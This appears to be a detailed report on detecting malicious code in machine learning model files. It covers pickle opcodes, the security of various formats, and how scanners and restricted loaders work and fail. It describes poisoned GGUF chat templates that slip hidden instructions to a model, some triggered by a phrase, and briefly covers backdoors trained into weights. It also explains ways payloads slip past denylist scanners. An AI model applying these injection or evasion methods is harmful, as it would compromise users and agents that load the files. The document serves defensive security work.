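# Detecting malicious payloads in machine learning model files: threat catalogues, scanner tests and format coverage

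## How a model file can carry a malicious payload

A trained machine learning model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job. A large language model has billions of them. To share a model, its developer saves the weights to a file, which users then load into memory. The file usually has to hold more than the weights. Weights are grouped into blocks called tensors, and the program loading them needs each tensor's name and shape, as well as the calculations that connect the tensors (the model's structure, or architecture). Some model files omit the architecture, so the user has to get it elsewhere. Others contain all of it, along with settings and small pieces of processing code.

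Most people download the models they use from a model hub, a site where anyone can publish a model. Hugging Face, the largest hub, had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November, when Düzgün scanned them all (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). In several widely used formats, a model file contains instructions as well as data, although people tend to treat it as data alone. The loading program carries out these instructions while it rebuilds the model in memory, a process known as deserialization. An attacker who adds instructions to such a file can therefore run code on the computer of everyone who loads it. The part of the file that does the attacker's work is called the payload.

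Formats are designed this way for convenience. Python, the main language of machine learning, lets programmers define their own kinds of object, and a format limited to numbers, text and lists cannot describe them. A format that records the steps for rebuilding an object can describe nearly anything. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) call these formats code-based and contrast them with data-based formats, which only describe what a model contains.

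### Loading a pickle, step by step

Pickle, Python's built-in storage format, is the code-based format that matters most. The security firm Trail of Bits explained in *Never a dill moment* (2021) that a pickle is a compiled program and that Python includes a small virtual machine to run it. The program is a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, which the machine runs in order. The machine keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of objects where it can add or remove only the top one.

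The documentation of Python's *pickle* module demonstrates the danger with a harmless file that makes the operating system print "hello world". The example here is simpler still and calls Python's own `print` function on the word "hello". Python also comes with a disassembler, `pickletools`, which lists the instructions in a pickle without executing them. For this file it gives:

```
 0: c    GLOBAL     'builtins print'
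16: (    MARK
17: S    STRING     'hello'
26: t    TUPLE      (MARK at 16)
27: R    REDUCE
28: .    STOP
```

The number on the left is the position in the file, and the character after it is the byte that encodes the instruction.

- `GLOBAL` imports a callable, which means a Python function or class that a file can ask the loader to import and run. The machine opens the module `builtins`, finds `print` there and puts the function on the stack. Nothing appears on the screen yet.
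- `MARK` puts a marker on the stack, so that a later instruction can tell how far down to reach.
- `STRING` puts the text "hello" on top.
- `TUPLE` gathers everything above the marker into one bundle of arguments. The stack now holds the function and, above it, the bundle.
- `REDUCE` takes both off the stack and calls the function with those arguments. This is the moment at which the word appears. The function's result goes back on the stack, and since `print` has no result to give, that is Python's empty value, `None`.
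- `STOP` ends the program. The user receives whatever lies on top of the stack as the loaded object, here `None`.

*Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* gives an example of a file that lists the contents of a directory when loaded. It has the same six instructions, with a different function and different text.

This is dangerous because the call happens before the loader returns anything, so a user who loads a file to inspect the result has already run the payload. The result can also look normal. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* includes a demonstration file that runs an inserted call and then returns the original data intact, and an attacker can do the same with a working model.

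Pickle's limits give little protection. The virtual machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. A pickle also cannot contain the body of a function, because Python stores functions and classes by name only, and the module that defines them has to exist on the computer that loads the file. But every Python installation already has functions that run operating-system commands or execute source code supplied as text, so a file only needs to name one of them and call it. A file can also run code without making a call, because Python executes a module's code when it imports the module. Trail of Bits therefore counts `GLOBAL` as dangerous even without a `REDUCE` after it.

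Benign models use the same mechanism. A Python class can define a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a callable and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file, and the loader makes the call. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor class that registers a function for reading its weights from disk. Because an import followed by a call is ordinary in a model file, judging whether a file is malicious depends on which callable it names and what it does with that callable.

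*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the instructions that deserve attention into three groups: imports, invocations and alterations. `REDUCE` is one of several instructions that can invoke something. Others create an object from a class, and `BUILD`, which restores an object's saved state, can trigger one of that object's methods. Alterations add to or overwrite the contents of an existing object, which may lie outside the model, in Python's internal tables. One such table, the extension registry, lets a pickle import a callable by number. Earlier instructions can change which callable a number refers to, so reading each instruction in isolation is not enough.

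Python's documentation warns that the pickle module "is not secure", but the format persists because so much software and so many existing models depend on it. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle-based file in March 2025. Repositories that offered only pickle-based files accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and checked doubtful files individually. Kellas and colleagues included repositories of every age and identified files by extension. The two figures are consistent with most new models using other formats while old files stay online, but the differences between the studies mean they do not show a fall from 45% to 9%.

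### Eight formats compared

The table draws on Digregorio and colleagues, Kellas and colleagues, Düzgün, the file-format notes in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, and the GGUF specification from ggml, the software library the format was made for. "By design" means the format's normal features allow it, without any bug in the loader.

| Format | What it stores | Can it run code by design? | When? |
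|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object, as instructions for rebuilding it | Yes | On loading |
| PyTorch archive | A ZIP file with one pickle and the raw tensor data | Yes, unless the user loads it in weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6 | On loading |
| joblib | Models from the library scikit-learn, by way of pickle | Yes | On loading |
| Keras | A ZIP file with a JSON description of the model, and its weights; older files use the HDF5 format | Yes, if safe mode is off | On loading |
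| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of calculations, weights and optional extra files | Yes, through the operations in the graph | Mainly when the model is used |
| ONNX | A graph built from a fixed set of operators, and weights | No arbitrary code; external libraries can add operators | Operators run when the model is used |
| GGUF | Metadata, a tensor table and weights; often a chat template | No Python code; the template is a small program in a restricted language | Before each reply |
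| safetensors | Weights and a description of the tensors | No | Never |

A model file's extension reveals little about its contents. For example, PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, has normally saved `.pt` and `.pth` files as ZIP archives since version 1.6. Each archive contains a pickle named `data.pkl`, a folder of raw numbers, and two small entries that record the byte order and a version number. Only the pickle can carry instructions, so checking the file requires unpacking the archive and finding the pickle. Other tools wrap their pickles in other containers.

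Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default loaded that pickle in weights-only mode, which runs only callables on a list of permitted ones (an allowlist). PyTorch's developers warn that a file can still crash or stall the program in this mode, and that memory corruption might still be possible. In their documentation, they recommend turning the restriction off for old files that contain a whole model object instead of its weights. That is reasonable for one's own old files but bad advice for files from strangers.

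Keras, a library for building neural networks that usually runs on top of Google's TensorFlow, lets a model's author put custom Python code in a Lambda layer. With safe mode off, the loader runs that code from the file. Many Lambda layers do something harmless, such as rescaling an input. The Lambda layer is an example of a dangerous capability, a construct that could run code whether or not a particular file misuses it. Much of the disagreement about scanner results comes from counting such files differently.

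SavedModel and ONNX both store a graph of calculations in protocol buffers, a compact data format. TensorFlow has operations that read and write files or use the network, and Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which a model abuses such operations while it is running. TensorFlow's developers describe SavedModel as insecure for untrusted models. ONNX restricts a model to predefined operators. Digregorio and colleagues judge that this makes arbitrary code execution unlikely, but it also means that many scikit-learn models cannot use the format. Kellas and colleagues, however, list ONNX alongside SavedModel as a format with operations that someone could abuse in particular settings, though they knew of no real attack through either.

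Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 to avoid the problem. The format effectively encodes only weight values, so its loader needs very few kinds of operation. Independent auditors have also examined the format.

### GGUF, chat templates and the files around a model

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use the GGUF format. According to ggml's specification, a GGUF file opens with the four letters "GGUF", a version number, and counts of the tensors and metadata entries. The metadata follows as pairs of names and values, such as the model's architecture and its author. A table then lists each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position. The weights fill the rest of the file, after padding that makes them start at a multiple of 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another value.

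None of these parts has an instruction to import a Python function, but one metadata entry usually contains a program called the chat template, written in the Jinja2 language. A language model reads a single stretch of text, and the template merges the user's messages, the earlier replies and any standing instructions into that text. *whats in a gguf*, by NobodyWho, which develops software for running local models, notes that Jinja2 has loops, conditions and variables, so every chat application needs an interpreter for it. The template that comes with Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long.

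According to Düzgün, the common C++ runtimes execute the template in a restricted engine without Python, where older tricks for reaching the operating system through a template fail. But a malicious template can still do harm from inside the engine by adding text to the conversation that the model reads and the user never sees. This text could be an instruction to recommend a certain command, or to run one if the model is working as an agent with shell access. The attack is complete when the user or the agent runs the command. The template can also stay inactive until a certain phrase appears in the user's message.

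An attacker can also hide a payload at the end of a GGUF file. GGUF loaders read only the byte ranges that the header and tensor table define, so an attacker can append an entire program after the last tensor without changing how the model behaves. The program does nothing until something extracts and runs it, but Düzgün found attackers using a chat template to do this. By contrast, the safetensors loader rejects any file if its declared tensors do not fill it exactly.

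Despite that strictness, a safetensors model can still be unsafe, because its repository contains other files. Safetensors and PyTorch models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file next to the weights. And because a weights-only file doesn't include the architecture, the user often needs Python code from the same stranger. Digregorio and colleagues describe this as moving the trust problem elsewhere. Their clearest example is PyTorch Hub, a loading service built into PyTorch. A single command can download any public GitHub repository and run the Python script in it that sets up the model. PyTorch Hub does not scan that script, and a clean scan of the weights does not show that the script is safe.

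### Why JSON is not automatically safe

JSON is a plain text format for numbers, text, lists and named fields, and it has no instruction for calling a function. Python's documentation recommends it over pickle for untrusted data because reading JSON does not in itself let anyone run code. But if a program reads a function's name from a JSON file and calls that function, whoever wrote the file can choose which function runs, as with pickle.

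A model file can run malicious code even when the library that loads it has security protections. Keras has a safe mode, which is on by default. Skops is a Hugging Face library for saving scikit-learn models, and its developers advertise it as a secure replacement for pickle. Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both libraries and found three vulnerabilities in each. They built a working demonstration of every vulnerability, and all six let a model file run arbitrary code when loaded. CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, now lists them all.

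Four of the six flaws arose when the loader converted JSON to Python objects. In the first Keras flaw, the loader expected the name of a model layer but accepted functions from unrelated Python modules. Keras 3.9 fixed this with an allowlist of trusted modules, most of them Keras's own. The second flaw let attackers bypass the allowlist by using only functions from inside Keras, one of which could turn off safe mode. The developers then limited the loader to objects that belong to a class meant for saving, and blocked several internal functions by name. In Skops, the user must review and approve a list of types that the library does not trust before the model loads. Two flaws undermined that review because the loader checked one part of an entry and acted on another. A user could approve a harmless type, such as Python's integer, while the loader used something else. Version 0.12.0 checks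 what the loader actually uses.

The remaining two arose because the libraries still supported older, less safe ways of loading models. Keras accepted the safe-mode setting for files in the old HDF5 format but silently ignored it until version 3.11.3, which extended the protection to them. A Skops function for writing model documentation silently switched to joblib whenever a file was not a ZIP archive. Since version 0.13.0, the user has had to permit that switch explicitly.

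Saving a model as JSON can be safer than saving it as pickle. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can save models as JSON files that contain no executable code, because the library supplies the fixed structure and the file only fills in values. A Keras file has more control over what the loader builds. The more kinds of object a format can rebuild, the more the loader's checks have to catch, whatever notation the file uses. Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told the researchers that "models are code" and that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary.

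Users seem to trust Keras's safe mode. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models how comfortable they would feel running certain commands. With safe mode on, their average comfort rating rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number who worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, but the effect was large. The fixes also help only users who install them, and Keras versions from 2023 were still being downloaded far more than most newer releases.

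### When the payload runs

The examples so far include both load-time and runtime threats, and the difference matters for detection. Load-time threats, such as a malicious pickle, a Lambda layer with safe mode off, and the Keras and Skops exploits, run when the model is loaded. Runtime threats act only when someone uses the loaded model. Examples are a SavedModel graph that accesses files during a calculation and a chat template that activates when a particular phrase appears. Loading a model in a sealed environment without using it therefore tests only for load-time threats.

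Harmful behaviour can also be trained into a model's weights. For example, someone can train a model to give harmful advice when a certain phrase appears and answer normally otherwise. The file contains no imports, calls or scripts, and its weights look like any other model's, so a tool that searches files for code won't find anything. Detecting the behaviour requires testing the model or studying its internals.

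A poisoned chat template produces the same symptom as a trigger trained into the model, which is misbehavior on cue, but the template is a readable script that a file scanner can inspect. Trail of Bits describes another mixed case, in which code in a pickle file alters the model during loading, perhaps only on computers in a certain time zone. The code damages the weights, but a scanner can still find it because it is stored in the file.

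### Counting a scanner's mistakes

A scanner sorts files, and anyone comparing scanners needs a way to count the errors. Suppose that a collection holds 1,000 model files, of which 20 are malicious, and that a scanner gives these results:

| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 malicious files | 18 true positives | 2 false negatives |
| 980 harmless files | 49 false positives | 931 true negatives |

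Recall is the share of malicious files that the scanner catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false negative rate is the remainder, 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags by mistake, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. The scanner raised 67 alarms and 18 were right, so precision is about 27%. Some studies combine precision and recall into a single figure, the F1 score:

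F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For this scanner it comes to 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

If one file in fifty is malicious, a scanner with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate will be wrong in nearly three out of four alarms, because harmless files so heavily outnumber malicious ones. On a test set of 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, the same scanner would catch 450 and wrongly flag 25, for a precision of 95%. Recall and the false positive rate stay about the same across collections of similar files, but precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of malicious files, which is much lower than one in fifty on a public hub.

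These measures assume that every scan ends in a verdict of malicious or clean. In practice, some scans crash, never finish or meet a format that the tool does not support. When Qin and colleagues compare existing scanners, they calculate each scanner's error rates only over the files it managed to scan, and separately report the share of files it scanned. If the scanner in the example had crashed on 5 of the 20 malicious files and caught 14 of the other 15, its recall would be 93% by that method and 70% over all 20.

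## How scanners and restricted loaders reach a verdict

A static scanner inspects a model file without loading it. A dynamic scanner loads or runs the model in isolation and records what it does. A restricted loader checks the file while loading it for the user, and stops if the file names a callable outside an allowlist. Static scanning is usually much faster than dynamic scanning. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports a median of 0.07 seconds per model for the static scanner PickleScan, against 12.3 seconds for the paper's own dynamic scanner, ModelShield.

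### Denylists of callables

PickleScan is an open-source scanner that Hugging Face built with Microsoft, according to the software security company JFrog. It looks for pickles in a file, unpacking the archive if there is one. It then reads the pickle instructions with Python's disassembler, without executing them, and records the module and name of everything the file imports. The `GLOBAL` instruction contains both, but the newer `STACK_GLOBAL` takes them from the stack, so a scanner has to work out which text the earlier instructions put there.

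PickleScan looks up each import in its lists and rates it safe, suspicious or dangerous, as Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin explain in *SafePickle* (2026). A file can pass with a suspicious import. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an example in *PYSEC 2026 1790*. PickleScan rated a Python function that can start other programs as only suspicious, so malicious files that called it got through. The suggested patch adds the function to the dangerous list.

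A denylist covers only the callables that someone has thought to include, so it fails whenever an attacker finds a dangerous one that is missing. Hugging Face describes its lists as a best effort and does not audit Python packages for safety. Chhabria counts more than 60 published security advisories against PickleScan in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*. One of the most serious involved a Python function that fetches any other function when given its name as text. PickleScan checked the fetching function, which was not on its list, and ignored the text. In another case, the list included a class's method but not the standalone function of the same name. The maintainers fixed both gaps.

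Denylists also produce false alarms because they check a callable's name but not its arguments. Python's `getattr` function, which fetches a part of an object by name, is useful to attackers. But Ohayon and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's Transformers library also writes it into a common settings file, `training_args.bin`. A denylist that includes `getattr` therefore flags these harmless files, but leaving it out means missing some attacks.

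ModelScan, by the security company Protect AI, applies the same principle to pickle, Keras and SavedModel files. In the last two, it searches for unsafe layers and operations. It has the same difficulty with these formats. Ali and Case found that it flagged two malicious SavedModel graphs because they contained operations that call other computers, but gave identical findings for harmless models with the same operations.

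A scanner often reports its verdict as an exit code, a number that another program uses to decide whether to accept the file. ModelScan returns 1 if it finds a problem, 2 if the scan fails and 3 if it receives no file in a supported format, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A program that rejects files only when the code is 1 will therefore accept files that ModelScan could not check.

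### Fickling and the allowlist of imports

Fickling, by Trail of Bits, converts a pickle into equivalent Python code and analyses that code without running it. For the "hello" file in the previous section, the code would import `print` and call it on the word "hello". This shows more than a list of imports does, but only if the conversion is correct. Chhabria reports a bug, since fixed, in which Fickling mishandled one of the instructions that call functions. The call could be missing from the converted code, and Fickling would then rate the file as probably safe.

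Fickling's older checks rely on a list of unsafe imports, and for a time they treated Python's whole standard library as probably safe. Its newer scanner for machine learning files uses an allowlist and flags every import that is not on it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* sets four conditions for a safe import:

- It cannot run code or lead to code being run, in any form.
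- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or obtain references to objects already in memory.
- It cannot start another round of deserialization, even indirectly.

The developers examined 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories and put the harmless imports on the list. A short list covered most popular models because they use the same few imports. In the developers' own test, the scanner caught every malicious file and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, but the developers had made the malicious files by injecting payloads into clean ones.

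An allowlist catches even dangerous callables that nobody has thought of, because it rejects anything not on the list. However, it also flags harmless models with unusual imports, and it depends on the list being correct. Users can add imports to Fickling's list when they are sure a file is safe. They can also have Fickling enforce the list during loading with one line of code, which turns the scanner into a restricted loader.

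### ModelAudit's checks across formats

ModelAudit is a static scanner with a separate set of checks for each format, 44 sets in total according to PyPI's *ModelAudit* page. It unpacks archives and runs the matching checks on every file inside. The table gives examples from the tool's documentation, Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*.

| Format | What ModelAudit looks for |
|---|---|
| Pickle | Suspicious imports and calls, embedded executables, encoded text, web addresses |
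| SavedModel | Operations that access files, run commands or call Python functions |
| Keras | Lambda layers, custom layers, Python files or executables in the archive |
| ONNX | Custom operators, references to outside data files, mismatched sizes |
| GGUF | Faulty headers or tensors, suspicious metadata, code execution through the chat template |
| safetensors | Faulty headers, wrong tensor positions, suspicious metadata |
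| ZIP archive | Paths leading outside the target folder, compression above 100 to 1 |

The checks for chat templates look for attempts to break out of the template engine and run code. The documentation lists no check for the attack Düzgün describes, in which a template stays inside the engine and slips instructions into the model's conversation. ModelAudit also has a statistical check that looks for neurons with unusually large weights or weights unlike their neighbours'. Such neurons may indicate a backdoor trained into the model, but they can also occur naturally. The check is off by default for large language models.

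For pickles, ModelAudit combines lists of known dangers with an allowlist and grades its findings by severity. A "critical" finding does not always mean an attack. Chhabria, an engineer who works on the tool, presents several files as true positives that most scanners on Hugging Face missed, but three of them, as described, look more like files with dangerous capabilities than attacks. One creates an object of a class called `ImageTokenizer`, defined in the user's main program. A pickle stores classes by name only, so the file cannot supply that class's code. The other two call a PyTorch function that rebuilds data from stored bytes. That function can start a second round of deserialization, where a payload could hide, but Chhabria describes no payload in either file.

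Some warnings are about the user's software more than the file. In Chhabria's sample output, ModelAudit warns about a flaw in old versions of PyTorch, which the user can fix by upgrading. Ali and Case found that such warnings contributed to ModelAudit's false alarms on harmless models. ModelAudit also reports when it has read only part of a file, and it reports RAR archives as unsupported instead of skipping them.

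Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI applications, maintains ModelAudit. PyPI's signed record for version 0.2.45, the version Ali and Case tested, traces it to Promptfoo's code repository. Ali and Case instead credit the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and cite a GitHub address under a name associated with it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported on 9 March that OpenAI planned to buy Promptfoo. OpenAI said it would keep building Promptfoo's open-source project, and the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it would remain open source.

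### SafePickle's trained classifier

SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, ignores the names of callables altogether. It counts how often each kind of instruction occurs in a pickle and divides by the total:

share of instruction *i* = number of times *i* occurs ÷ number of instructions in the file

The classifier receives only this list of shares. To train it, the researchers collected 727 pickle-based files from Hugging Face, converted each to readable Python code, and labelled 648 benign and 79 malicious after inspecting the code. They trained several kinds of classifier on the labelled files. They also tried anomaly detectors, which learn only from benign files and flag whatever differs from them.

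This approach needs no list of forbidden functions, so swapping one function for another doesn't help an attacker. But the classifier also cannot distinguish harmless functions from dangerous ones. The "hello" file has six different instructions, each making up one sixth of the total. The file in Python's documentation that makes the operating system print "hello world" has the same six, and so would a file that made it delete the user's documents. SafePickle must therefore give all three the same verdict.

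A large file can also hide a small payload. If an attacker adds six instructions to a pickle that already has 10,000, no instruction type's share of the total changes by more than 0.06 percentage points. The classifier may still detect the payload if it contains an instruction that ordinary models rarely use. The classifier learns what malicious pickles tend to look like, which is useful for sorting files but provides little information about what a particular file will do.

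### Antivirus engines

Antivirus programs compare files with signatures, patterns taken from known malware. They can recognise an ordinary virus inside a model file, but they need signatures written for models to recognise a malicious pickle. Cisco, which develops the free antivirus engine ClamAV, has added such signatures for common formats including `.pt` and `.pkl`. ClamAV 1.5 can also identify AI model files and so apply rules meant for them. The statement on Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits is out of date.

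VirusTotal collects the results of dozens of antivirus engines. A user can upload a file for scanning or send only its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Ohayon and colleagues tested VirusTotal by sending hashes, and counted a file as malicious if any engine had ever flagged it. A hash lookup only retrieves earlier results. A new malicious file has none, and changing a single byte of an old one changes its hash. The test therefore shows what VirusTotal already had on record about those files, not how well its engines would have scanned them.

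### Restricted loaders

When a pickle imports something, Python's loader looks up the name with a method called `find_class`, which programmers can override. A restricted loader's version checks the name against an allowlist and, if the name is missing, raises an error before the import happens, so the payload never runs. A rejected file isn't necessarily malicious, since it may only need a harmless callable that the list lacks.

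PyTorch's weights-only loader uses one fixed list of permitted callables, designed for models that PyTorch itself produces. Kellas and colleagues examined the callables in 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle-based models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a callable that the loader forbids. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Their models used only 36 different forbidden callables, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Users can permit extra callables, but some library maintainers have responded to complaints by switching the protection off.

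PickleBall, by the same researchers, makes a separate allowlist for each library. It works in two stages:

1. It analyses the library's source code, starting from the class of model the user wants to load. It finds the classes of all the objects that such a model can contain, then the classes of the objects inside those, and so on. It also finds the functions that the library uses to rebuild each kind of object.
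2. When the user loads a model, PickleBall takes the place of Python's pickle module and permits only what it found in the first stage.

Suppose a library has a class `Model` whose weights belong to a class `Tensor`, and the function `read_weights_to_tensor` rebuilds `Tensor` objects. PickleBall would allow those three names for this library. It would refuse `print`, because nothing in the source code indicates that a model needs it. PickleBall bases its list of allowed names on the library's own code, so nobody has to guess what attackers might use.

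PickleBall's analysis is imperfect because Python programs can create and rename things in ways that are not obvious from the source code. In its developers' test, PickleBall blocked every malicious model but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones. Ali and Case attribute the failed loads to mismatched module names, attributes added from outside a class, outdated callables and models that load a second pickle later. Ohayon and colleagues object that PickleBall needs a separate policy and verified benign models for each library.

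Restricted loaders process the hostile file on the user's computer, which carries a risk that static scanners avoid. A mistake in the loader can let the payload run, as happened with a flaw in the weights-only mode of older PyTorch versions. An attacker may also be able to do harm by combining permitted callables. Kellas and colleagues accept this and claim only that PickleBall makes attacks harder by limiting attackers to the code it allows.

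### Dynamic scanners before ModelShield

A program has to make system calls, which are requests to the operating system, to open a file (for example, with `openat`), use the network (`connect`) or start another program (`execve`). A payload has to make system calls to do most kinds of damage, however an attacker disguises it in the file, and a dynamic scanner can record them.

Deciding which system calls are suspicious is hard, because loading a single PyTorch model can involve thousands of them. ModelTracer, which Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli presented in 2024, records both Python activity and system calls while a model loads. Ali and Case say the tool picks out calls such as `connect` and `execve`, and people then review the results by hand. They report that 84% of the models it flagged were harmless, because ordinary software makes the same calls.

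DynaHug, which Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun presented in 2026, instead learns how benign models normally behave. It loads them in a sealed environment, counts their system calls and trains a classifier to recognise the usual pattern. It treats any model that departs from this pattern as malicious. Models for different tasks behave differently, so DynaHug needs a classifier for each task. When Ali and Case applied a classifier trained on text-generation models to a mixed collection, it flagged every file. Both tools watch only the loading phase, so they miss runtime threats, and DynaHug accepts only PyTorch files.

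### How ModelShield ties system calls to a model

ModelShield, which Ali and Case presented in 2026, both loads a model and runs it. It supports 36 formats and tries to establish which model operation led to each system call:

1. It identifies the format from the model's metadata, the file extension and the first bytes of the file. It then generates a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model.
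2. It replaces the functions for loading and using models with wrappers. When a program calls `torch.load`, for example, the wrapper creates an identifier for that operation. It writes the identifier and the current phase, loading or execution, into a table inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The entry belongs to the thread that made the call, a thread being one line of work within a program.
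3. The wrapper runs the real `torch.load` on the same thread. Whenever the thread makes a system call, a small monitoring program in the kernel looks up its entry and attaches the identifier and phase to the record.
4. If the thread starts another thread or process, the monitoring program copies the entry to it. When a payload launches a shell and the shell connects to the attacker's server, ModelShield can therefore trace the connection back to the loading of the model.

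Machine learning libraries often keep a pool of threads and reuse them for unrelated jobs. ModelShield updates a thread's entry before each job so that the thread doesn't carry an old identifier into it. It also records which process started which, and uses this record to assign system calls that arrive before their entry has been copied. If every other method fails, it assigns the call to the model it is currently analysing.

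The identifier shows which model was loading or running when a system call happened. PyTorch's own code also runs inside `torch.load` and its calls get the same identifier, so the identifier can't show whether an instruction in the file caused the call. ModelShield can use it to exclude the activity of unrelated programs, but still has to distinguish an attack from PyTorch's normal work.

### Why the events have to be linked

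ModelShield does this with 195 patterns, grouped into eight classes of attack. Each pattern is a sequence of steps. The pattern for stealing a private key, for example, matches a program that opens the key file, reads from it, connects to an outside address and sends data. ModelShield goes through the recorded calls in order, separately for loading and execution, and tracks which steps of each pattern it has matched. It reports an attack when it has matched every step of a pattern.

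Order alone would cause false alarms. A harmless program may read `/etc/hosts`, a system file that matches computer names to addresses, and later connect to a server to download weights. A scanner that checked only the order could mistake this for someone reading a system file and sending it away. Patterns that involve more than one resource therefore require evidence that the steps belong together:

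- Steps that involve a file must concern the same file path.
- Steps that involve the network must use the same socket, the operating system's handle for a connection.
- When a pattern goes from reading a file to sending data, the number of bytes sent must be plausible given the number read.

The third condition allows for encoding. If a payload reads a 3,000-byte file, sending it unchanged takes 3,000 bytes, while Base64, a common way of writing data as text, takes about 4,000 and hexadecimal takes 6,000. ModelShield would accept any of these sizes as a match, with some allowance for the extra text that network protocols add. A 200-byte request for model weights would be far too small to match. A match is indirect evidence because ModelShield compares the amounts of data, not the contents.

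Most patterns require a harmful action to follow the opening of a sensitive file. Exceptions include a pattern for reading stored credentials while a model is running. ModelShield also looks for repeated cycles of no fixed length, such as ransomware opening, reading and rewriting one file after another, or a cryptocurrency miner continually exchanging messages with a server.

The patterns cover only behaviour that someone has described. To find behaviour they missed, Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the recorded calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one that used a hidden command to run `touch`, a program that creates an empty file or updates a file's dates. The researchers confirmed this by hand before adding a pattern for it. GPT-5.5 also confidently called a harmless model malicious, which shows why its findings needed checking.

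ModelShield can only detect what happens during the test. A payload may run only on a certain input or date, or need a package that the test computer lacks. ModelShield missed five malicious models because of missing packages and caught all five once the researchers had installed them. It runs on Linux, so it also misses payloads that work only on Windows. Ali and Case recommend using it with static scanners, which can find a payload even if it never runs.

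### Three harmless files and three kinds of answer

The "hello" file from the previous section calls `print` directly. Hugging Face's demonstration file also prints a message, but it passes the `print` command as text to `exec`, which runs Python source code. The file in Python's documentation runs an operating system command that prints "hello world". All three only print text, yet the methods differ in their verdicts on them.

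| Method | `print` called directly | `print` run through `exec` | Operating system prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| Allowlist | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| ModelShield | Passes | Passes | Probably flags |

A typical denylist contains `exec` and the function that runs operating-system commands, because both can do almost anything. There is little reason to include `print`. PickleScan might rate an import of `print` as suspicious, but the file would still pass. The first two files print text in the same way when run, and a denylist distinguishes them only by the names they contain.

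An allowlist blocks all three. `print` arguably meets Trail of Bits' four conditions for a safe import, but a model does not need it, so there is no reason to list it.

ModelShield passes the first two files because the only system calls the payload adds write text to the screen. When Ali and Case tested it on Kellas and colleagues' collection of models, it passed all 16 files that were labelled malicious but only printed text. The result for the third file is less certain and could depend on the details. Running a command normally starts a shell, and ModelShield has a pattern for that, but it at first passed the model that ran `touch`.

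The denylist checks for known dangerous names, the allowlist for anything a model does not need, and ModelShield for harmful behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether a stranger has inserted code into a model would want all three files flagged, while someone investigating an attack might prefer ModelShield's verdict. In an accuracy test, which scanner is counted as wrong depends on how the researchers label such a file.

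### How Hugging Face scans uploads

Hugging Face shows results from five scanning services on its file pages:

- ClamAV checks every file whenever someone changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page. Cisco provides the scanning.
- PickleScan lists the imports in pickle files and highlights suspicious ones.
- Guardian is Protect AI's commercial scanner. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes it as examining the paths that stored code could take when it runs.
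- JFrog's scanner first looks for code that runs when a model loads, then analyses whether that code is malicious. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, the aim is to reduce false positives.
- VirusTotal's results have appeared since October 2025, when VirusTotal (2025) announced the partnership. It was also adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan to its own service.

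Chhabria and Ohayon et al. say that Hugging Face uses Protect AI's ModelScan, but Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI lists Guardian instead. A test of the free ModelScan program therefore does not measure the scanner Hugging Face runs. Outsiders cannot inspect the rules of Guardian or JFrog's scanner, so the descriptions of how these scanners work rely on the companies' statements.

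Hugging Face combines five scanner results into one security status for each file, which the *Interface* page for its JavaScript software defines as a single text field. Its documentation does not explain how it chooses the status when the scanners disagree. One unsafe file is enough to trigger a warning for the whole repository, and the warning disappears when the owner removes that file.

Scanners can disagree about the same file. For the file with the `ImageTokenizer` class, Chhabria shows that VirusTotal, JFrog and Protect AI reported no issue, PickleScan listed suspicious imports for information only, and ClamAV rated the file suspicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious ones lack the mark. If a file has no mark at all, the scan may not have started, may still be running or may have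 failed. Users can learn more from the separate results on the file's page than from the label, but a scanner may report "no issue" there because it does not understand the format.

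## Reports of malicious models found in use

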